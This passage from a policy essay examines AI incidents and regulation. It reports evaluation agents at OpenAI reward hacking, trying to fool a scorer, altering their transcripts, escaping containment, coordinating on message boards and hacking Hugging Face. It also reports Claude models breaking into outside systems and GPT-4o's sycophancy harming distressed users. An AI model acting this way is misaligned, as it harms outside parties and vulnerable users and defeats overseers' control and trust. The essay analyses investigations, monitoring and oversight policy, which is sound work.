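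The investigators' most surprising finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer they expected to face worked. Many agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed, because the specified weakness did not let anyone break in. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent much of their effort on ways to fool it.

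The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting their fake solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, confirms that the whole effort did not improve their scores. Yet the company's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

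The difference matters for prevention. If agents are looking for the answers, a developer can keep the answers off the internet. That would not have helped here, because the agents already had them. Removing the impossible tasks would have been more useful, as would training models to stop and report a broken task, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

The message counts are fairly solid, but the motive is less certain because it is an interpretation of the agents' written reasoning. Three people could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and that it made mistakes they did not notice for some time. They spot-checked what they could and saw no sign that it lied to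 them, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, the investigators found that agents had made the record differ from what they had actually done. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but nobody has publicly reconciled them, because the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was not their job. This is awkward for regulators, because it means a system under investigation can alter some of the evidence.

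### Did the terms allow a real investigation?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, objected that its terms ruled out real independence.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It used this power to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and to remove some context about how the internal model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that the cuts did not affect their conclusions, except where noted.

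There was also pressure that was not in any contract. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, and the admission is also good evidence for Wildeford's side.

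The inquiry at OpenAI was not independent by the standard of plane crash investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel a company to provide evidence. Manufacturers help establish the facts because they know their aircraft best, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the findings itself.

The investigation still produced findings that OpenAI had little reason to invent. The report contains plenty that embarrasses the company, and it corrected the first explanation of the attack. The terms seem to have limited the scope of the investigation more than they harmed its findings. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how the company had investigated it, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. As a result, the public account of the missed warnings in May and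 June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. A court or regulator trying to decide who was at fault would need an independent account of those warnings.

At an event on 24 August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for a power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026). Such a power would deal with the problem of scope but would not by itself fix governments' shortage of technical staff.

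### What a root-cause inquiry would need

METR had described a more ambitious inquiry in an earlier proposal, which The Decoder summarised. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. METR had already counted 44 such incidents in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Independent researchers would lead a deeper investigation of the most serious ones, or at least review it closely. They would establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, as at OpenAI, and then ask what in the models' training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause.

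Investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, to test whether it behaves the same way in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for earlier cases. The most thorough method is ablation, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

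At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts. They could not run the internal model, which carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The company had cut off access to the model after the incident. This was sensible, but it ruled out the experiments that could best explain what had happened. A future inquiry would need an environment secure enough to run a model that has already escaped containment.

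The questions about training were outside the investigators' remit, so OpenAI answered them alone. Its staff reviewed past training runs and found that some agents had earned rewards for cheating, which made further cheating more likely. In one run that contributed to the internal model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply. OpenAI believes the message boards grew out of training in which it had rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

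OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation noticed afterward. Researchers could test it with an ablation, training a similar model without the teamwork exercises to see whether its agents still started leaving each other notes. If they did, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete, and so might some of OpenAI's fixes. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so investigators would probably have to start with smaller ones and accept some doubt about whether the results carry over.

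### Similar cases at other developers

By the time of the August event, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had joined OpenAI in announcing serious failures to contain AI agents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

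Anthropic's surprise was therefore more ordinary. OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier by finding flaws that nobody knew about, whereas at Anthropic the barrier was missing. An engineer could have discovered this before the tests by trying to open a website from inside the test environment.

The models' behaviour also differed. At OpenAI, some agents reasoned explicitly that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, and carried on. Anthropic's models had been given a false description of their situation, which partly excuses them. Anthropic still judged that they had acted against its intentions, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything in these four cases.

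Meta and Google confirmed incidents too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems. It is harder to blame OpenAI's culture or one piece of faulty software when several developers have had the same kind of accident. The similar accidents also suggest that other companies could have learned from an early warning. In May, OpenAI was probably one of very few organisations with evidence that agents under test would leave their assigned environment and use other people's accounts, but by September any developer running such a test had been warned.

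### What better checks would have caught

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. In August, OpenAI had attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which very persistent models faced impossible tasks and led one another astray through their messages. OpenAI said that it had tested the closed environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in outside software. It called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

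Some of this is convincing. No check could have listed the unknown flaws in advance, and there was little reason to expect that hundreds of agents would divide up the work and risk failing their own tasks to help the group. But in negligence cases courts generally ask whether somebody could have foreseen harm of the same broad kind, and do not require that anyone could have predicted each step. On that test OpenAI's position is much weaker, because most of the ingredients had already appeared in its own records:

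- Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend, has been a known problem for at least a decade.
- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board.
- Agents had set up a message board and reached the internet in May. On 26 May some used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face itself.
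- In early July responders found that agents had taken control of a service inside OpenAI's research environment.

It is unclear how much of the May activity on Hugging Face anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time, but the company knew about the July takeover when it resumed the evaluations two days later. Resuming them was a serious mistake, because the takeover was unexplained and OpenAI had good reason to find out what its agents were trying to do before running them again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, calls the decision to let the models carry on "utterly insane". That is harsher than the evidence supports, since the people who made the decision had fixed the flaw they knew about and apparently did not know about the message board.

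OpenAI has conceded part of the point, though not quite consistently. In the technical report it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the post of the same day it wrote "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

Before July, OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read models' chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, it found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

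OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident by teaching them to recognise this type of behaviour, so their success on the July transcripts does not show how well the earlier version would have done. An evaluation meant to measure a model's full hacking ability cannot simply use every safeguard designed to restrain the model, but it can use monitoring, because a monitor can watch an agent without making it less capable.

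An alert would also have needed someone to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's tools raised an alert and staff correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the June alert, which was genuine, staff would have had to stop the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

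## How are risks discovered after the public is already exposed?

Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and called the FBI, but a person who is growing too attached to a chatbot has no such team and may not notice anything wrong because the conversations feel good. Chatbots can also be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them even when this misleads or harms them. Users and their families encountered both problems before regulators had a category for either.

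### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement to go hungry, ChatGPT provided it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

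By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That Friday OpenAI published a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which acknowledged that, as well as flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

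The likely cause was a change in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

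OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before releasing it:

- Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- Experienced staff chatted with the model to get a feel for it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

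None of these tests tracked sycophancy, and their results looked good. Some staff who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who had liked it. The company has since called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was especially misleading because it measured quality by users' approval. The model's fault was that it had become too good at winning approval, so a more sycophantic model might have scored even better.

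This failure was mostly neglect rather than shared ignorance. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, and a forum post from that week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial of chatbots' psychological effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. So people at OpenAI had already stated the question, and a test was feasible, since the company started adding one to its release process within days of withdrawing the update. OpenAI was probably more surprised by how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It wrote that it had seen less of this a year earlier.

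OpenAI promised in the review to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. But when it released GPT-5 that August, it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress, as it acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

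ChatGPT now has more safeguards as well. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI has since added parental controls, reminders to take a break and a version for teenagers. It has also built a system that takes account of warning signs in earlier messages, because a risk may become clear only over time. It is uncertain how well these safeguards work. In November 2026, *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported experts' warnings that some safeguards may be ineffective and may not keep up with the technology.

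### How many people are affected?

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people show signs of serious distress or attachment when they use ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, so even a tiny percentage is a lot of people.

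| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

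Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot simply be added up.

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked mental health experts to review its definitions, and searched real conversations for matches. Rare events are hard to count this way because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in a hundred, then among 10,000 people it would flag the one who is ill and about 100 who are not. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. It did not publish error rates with the estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how far off they might be.

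The estimates also don't show how often ChatGPT caused harm. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. OpenAI reported that a recent update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide, but it did not give the rate before or after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference when over a million people a week have these conversations.

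OpenAI published scores from its new tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time, and the updated version met them 92% of the time. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the August model would have done much better on ordinary ones. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the right answer was sometimes in dispute.

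Only OpenAI could have produced these figures, because only OpenAI can search all of ChatGPT's conversations. Outsiders can run surveys, and GAO cites one in which nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. But a survey cannot show what the chatbot told them. OpenAI also chooses which figures to release. When eight states sued it in October 2026, it replied that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average can hide a small group who spend hours on it and are the most likely to be in trouble.

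### What the lawsuits revealed

The parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Around the same time, OpenAI admitted that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and named long conversations as an area to fix. A week after the suit, it announced further safeguards, though it said this work had already been under way.

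Seven more lawsuits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. By June 2026 there were at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). In October the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

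The families' main contribution has been their chat logs, which show how an exchange developed over weeks or months. A test with short, invented questions cannot show this. Courts can also compare the logs with the company's statements about safety. The claims about internal warnings could be even more informative, but they remain allegations until somebody produces the documents. A trial can bring out such documents, but many cases never reach trial. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies offering AI companions have settled five wrongful-death cases. The public usually learns little from a settlement, even if it compensates the family.

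### The FTC's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to supply information for a study without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked how the companies test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) later wrote to the FTC about the risks to older and disabled people, which the study had not focused on.

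With these orders, the FTC can get information that families cannot, such as how many users of each product show signs of distress. The orders can also expose neglect, because a company that never measured a harm has to admit it. The FTC has not published any results. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June 2026 that data was arriving and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year". Such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson had kept the number of companies small because he did not want the report to describe an industry that had already changed.

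Even so, a report in 2027 would come about two years after the GPT-4o update. Ferguson said, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement". Understanding the market before suing anyone is a reasonable way to avoid bad cases, but lawmakers did not wait. By June, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, while Ferguson still hoped the study would help legislators decide what to do. Florida sued OpenAI that month, and eight more states did so on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others.

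On the same day, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate investigation that could lead to lawsuits. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was over 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing. So the agency is now also learning through enforcement, though this investigation arose from incidents in which AI models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

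### China's measures of April 2026

China made rules first and will collect much of its information through them. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other government bodies issued measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports that an official named users' emotional dependence among the growing risks.

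*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises the measures. The rules make sycophancy a legal category by banning companies from "excessively catering to users" and from inducing emotional dependency. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. If a company detects that a user intends suicide, it must step in and promptly contact the person's guardian or emergency contact.

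Companies must also assess the safety of their services before launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Each assessment must cover how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages, and how the company handles complaints and emergencies. Companies submit the assessments to a provincial office of the internet regulator, which reviews such reports every year. The regulator could therefore routinely get information that the FTC had to request through a special study, though nothing public yet shows what it has learned.

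The measures might not have caught the GPT-4o update. They exclude services such as work assistants and question-answering tools that do not offer continuing emotional interaction, and it is unclear whether they cover a general chatbot that some users treat as a friend. OpenAI also considered its update fairly subtle, so a company in its position might not have reported it as a major change. The maximum fine is about $30,000, even for harm to someone's life or health, which is tiny for a large firm, although the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

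### What the public can contribute

Ordinary users exposed the GPT-4o problem in about three days, partly because the fault was easy to see in a single reply and millions of people got the new version at once. Emotional reliance develops slowly, and the person affected may be the last to complain about it. Parents or friends often have to report the problem instead, and they may not see the conversations until it is too late.

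Journalists can reveal facts that a company has kept private. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" chats with children. A month later, Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, cited the story in his statement supporting the orders to chatbot companies.

Whistleblowers can do the same from inside a company, if their contracts let them. In 2024 some complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used illegal confidentiality agreements to discourage staff from going to regulators. But whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody at the company has noticed. A tester who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have had little to tell a regulator, unless they also knew that the company had no test for sycophancy.

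Public incident databases keep such cases from being forgotten. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news reports. A smaller Japanese site, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), links its entry on the November 2025 lawsuits to entries on the GPT-4o update, the whistleblowers' complaint and the eight states' suits. A regulator could use linked entries like these to see whether a new complaint fits an old pattern.

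Outsiders can also test products themselves. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by the blogger Markus Brinsa, describes a test in which researchers held high-risk conversations with ChatGPT on accounts linked to parents' accounts. Two of the four parent accounts received no alert. This shows that the alerts can fail, but four accounts are far too few to estimate how often.

None of these sources can show how common a harm is. People report what upsets them, and journalists prefer dramatic cases, so a rise in reports may mean more harm, more users or just more attention. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people used the product in the same way without coming to harm.

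Showing that a chatbot caused a death is even harder. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT, some of them will die by suicide whether the chatbot helps, harms or has no effect. A log in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is strong evidence that the product failed, but researchers need a comparison, not just a log, to show that the person would otherwise have lived.

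For a few days in April 2025, an OpenAI update made its model too agreeable. The company could have checked whether signs of distress among users rose with the update and fell when the more balanced model returned, but its review contains no such analysis. A few days would be too short to detect slow harms like dependence. A longer randomised trial could detect them, but researchers could not ethically give some people a model they believed to be dangerous. They could instead compare the current safeguards with stronger ones.

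### Is harm the price of learning?

Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns. OpenAI expressed a similar view after the GPT-4o episode, writing that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. Restrictions have drawbacks too. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns against "moral panic" in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose wants safeguards that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. A lonely teenager with no access to a therapist might lose something valuable if chatbots refused to discuss feelings.

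Howell's argument is about harms that nobody can foresee, so it is no excuse for the GPT-4o update. Ambrose's preference for documented harms also has a drawback. If lawmakers act only once a harm has been documented, and nobody is studying it, the only documentation will be complaints from people who have already suffered.

The people harmed are mostly not the ones who decide to take the risk. A company gains users and data from an early release, while the worst harm falls on people in distress and their families. Volunteers in a medical trial are told about the risks beforehand and can leave at any time, and an ethics committee has to approve the plan. By contrast, OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance and later admitted that its release notes had said too little. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked to be able to review,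 defer or decline updates.

OpenAI proposed an extra round of testing with users who opt in, which would be fairer and expose fewer people. But volunteers are likely to be confident adults who enjoy trying new software, so testing on them may not show much about how a model affects a frightened 14-year-old. Testing on distressed teenagers would require their parents' consent and a clinician ready to step in. That would be slow and expensive, but without it the company learns how the model affects these teenagers only after release, when neither they nor their parents have agreed to a test.

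## Should regulators act before they have good evidence?

When users complained about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could bring back the previous model within days. Governments can rarely undo a decision so quickly. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty this creates for AI policy an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

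The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what needs changing. Once they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

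Experts draw opposite lessons from the history of the internet. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025) treat it as a missed opportunity. Engineers designed the early network for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, but it got out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had long known about the weaknesses, but governments dealt with one incident at a time, and the flaws remained when businesses moved online. Winter and Bullock (*Radical Optionality*, 2026) think the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks right in hindsight. They contrast it with a 1992 law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

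Both views could be right. Researchers could identify the early internet's security flaws, so engineers had specific problems to fix, whereas the taping law depended on a guess about which machines people would use to copy music.

### Waiting, and compensating for harm

Howell would write rules for particular uses of AI and focus on redress when harm occurs, with insurance as one way to pay for it. Her best argument is that people can be compensated for harm nobody foresaw, such as a patient's injury from an unexpected fault in a diagnostic tool. Her approach also leaves developers free to experiment.

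But insurers need to set a price, and they have no comparable records for AI catastrophes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that, unlike in poker, there is no exact model for calculating the odds. An insurer could still sell a policy by charging extra, capping the payout or excluding the worst cases, but then victims or taxpayers would bear the largest losses. To do better, insurers would need good records of AI incidents. Howell's proposal may therefore depend on some of the reporting rules that more interventionist writers want.

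Rules for specific uses of AI, such as banking or medicine, would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal test. General law did apply, but California did not sue until about four months later, too late to warn other developers.

### Preparing now and restricting later

Winter and Bullock, who both work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

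- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for this.

Governments should therefore start preparing now, because in an emergency they cannot quickly recruit scarce experts or set up secure ways to handle companies' secrets. Winter and Bullock want governments to collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, help companies guard against theft and pay technical staff better. They tell opponents of regulation that an unprepared government is likely to panic and regulate harshly. They tell people who want strict rules immediately that governments have a poor record of predicting technology.

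A Californian bill, SB 1047, supports the second point. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill's threshold would already have been out of date.

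Winter and Bullock argue that governments should accept almost any financial cost to build extra capacity, because even a 5% chance of improving the AI transition would justify the money. This argument leaves out the risk that a government will misuse that capacity. They describe a recent contract dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to turn powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against Anthropic, and for this reason they do not recommend wider emergency powers. Their caution is sensible, but they also say that the classic catastrophe scenarios require quick and decisive executive action. A government that followed their programme could therefore be well informed about an emergency but unable to stop it.

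The attack on Hugging Face, three months after their essay, supported their point about preparation. The public learned why the agents had acted as they did from outside investigators whom OpenAI had chosen to let in. According to LawAI, their colleague Mackenzie Arnold called for investigative powers, mandatory incident reporting, a clearer view of how companies use models internally, and a government response plan "in place before the next major incident".

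In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that large developers should answer a regulator's questions as companies, instead of only for particular models or uses. The rules might cover, for example, any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is arguably to reduce uncertainty. A regulator that oversees the whole company can ask about sabotage by staff, stolen secrets and models that never reach the public. Such a regulator could have asked OpenAI about its July tests.

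Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could miss a smaller company with a dangerous model. They also take no position on how strict the rules should be, but mention options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

### Reducing uncertainty and building resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They don't think governments should base policy on forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk, because those estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They favor policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

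One of these policies is to make learning a goal in itself. In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI. Governments could fund that research, monitor AI's uses and failures, and tell scientists which kinds of evidence would help with policy decisions. They could also compare policies by how much they would learn from each. For example, publishing a model's weights lets more people study it, while keeping them private makes it easier to monitor how customers use the model.

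The other main aim is resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early warning systems, stronger software defences and legal protection for researchers, which would be useful however AI develops. They oppose licences and other attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that criminals would ignore a licence and that falling costs would make the limits ever harder to enforce. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone.

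They returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces. The education writer Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with them, says they object to "extraordinary" interventions because such measures restrict people over harms that have not yet happened, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

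Hugging Face's defence in July is good evidence for resilience, even though the intruders copied some private code before its team stopped them. Other defences may work less well against attackers who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing protections against bioterrorism will also work when the terrorist uses AI. But Chan and colleagues warned that AI can help people design dangerous genetic sequences that DNA sellers' screening would miss.

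The idea of policies without regrets has a limit too. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support releasing open models, while asking governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. The chance to change course can therefore disappear on the day of release, which makes this an extreme case of Collingridge's problem.

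### Can a demand for evidence prevent people from getting it?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should act early because requiring strong evidence first can block the rules that would produce that evidence. The paper was partly a response to Newsom's veto and partly a response to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. That article said the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

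The argument has four steps:

1. The evidence that exists is a biased sample. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than subtle ones, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens.
2. Regulators who rely on this sample will neglect some risks.
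3. Companies have reasons not to fill the gaps. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write about dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.
4. Governments can require companies to produce the missing evidence without restricting what they build.

Casper and colleagues conclude that limited evidence is a reason to pass such rules. They distinguish "process" regulation, which governs how developers work, from "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. In food law, requiring nutrition labels is a process rule, while banning an ingredient is a substantive one. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one.

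The first step is somewhat one-sided. Companies can hide risks, but they can also exaggerate their models' power to impress investors, and people who study catastrophes have their own reasons to find them. This only slightly weakens the conclusion, since better evidence would also correct exaggerated fears. The third step matters most for shared ignorance, because engineers may never investigate a problem if their company expects to be penalized for what it writes down.

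The historical parallels, mainly with tobacco, are less convincing. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Yet in 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

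But the tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research and withheld what they knew. The tobacco case shows why regulators should be suspicious when an industry asks for more studies, but not what to do when the industry doesn't know either. Casper and colleagues also print remarks about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side, without names, and invite readers to guess which is which. The remarks do sound alike, but the same words can be a dishonest excuse in one debate and a fair description of the evidence in another.

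The ozone layer is a better parallel. Scientists predicted that chemicals used in sprays and refrigerators would damage it before anyone had detected the damage, and the prediction led people to look for it. The United States banned most sprays containing the chemicals in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. So governments can successfully restrict something before they observe the harm. But in that case they had a chemical theory of how the damage would occur, and nobody has a comparably precise theory of how an advanced AI system will behave.

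Regulators have sometimes been too cautious as well. Winter and Bullock blame heavy regulation of nuclear power for much of the air pollution that cleaner energy could have prevented, and think the regulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

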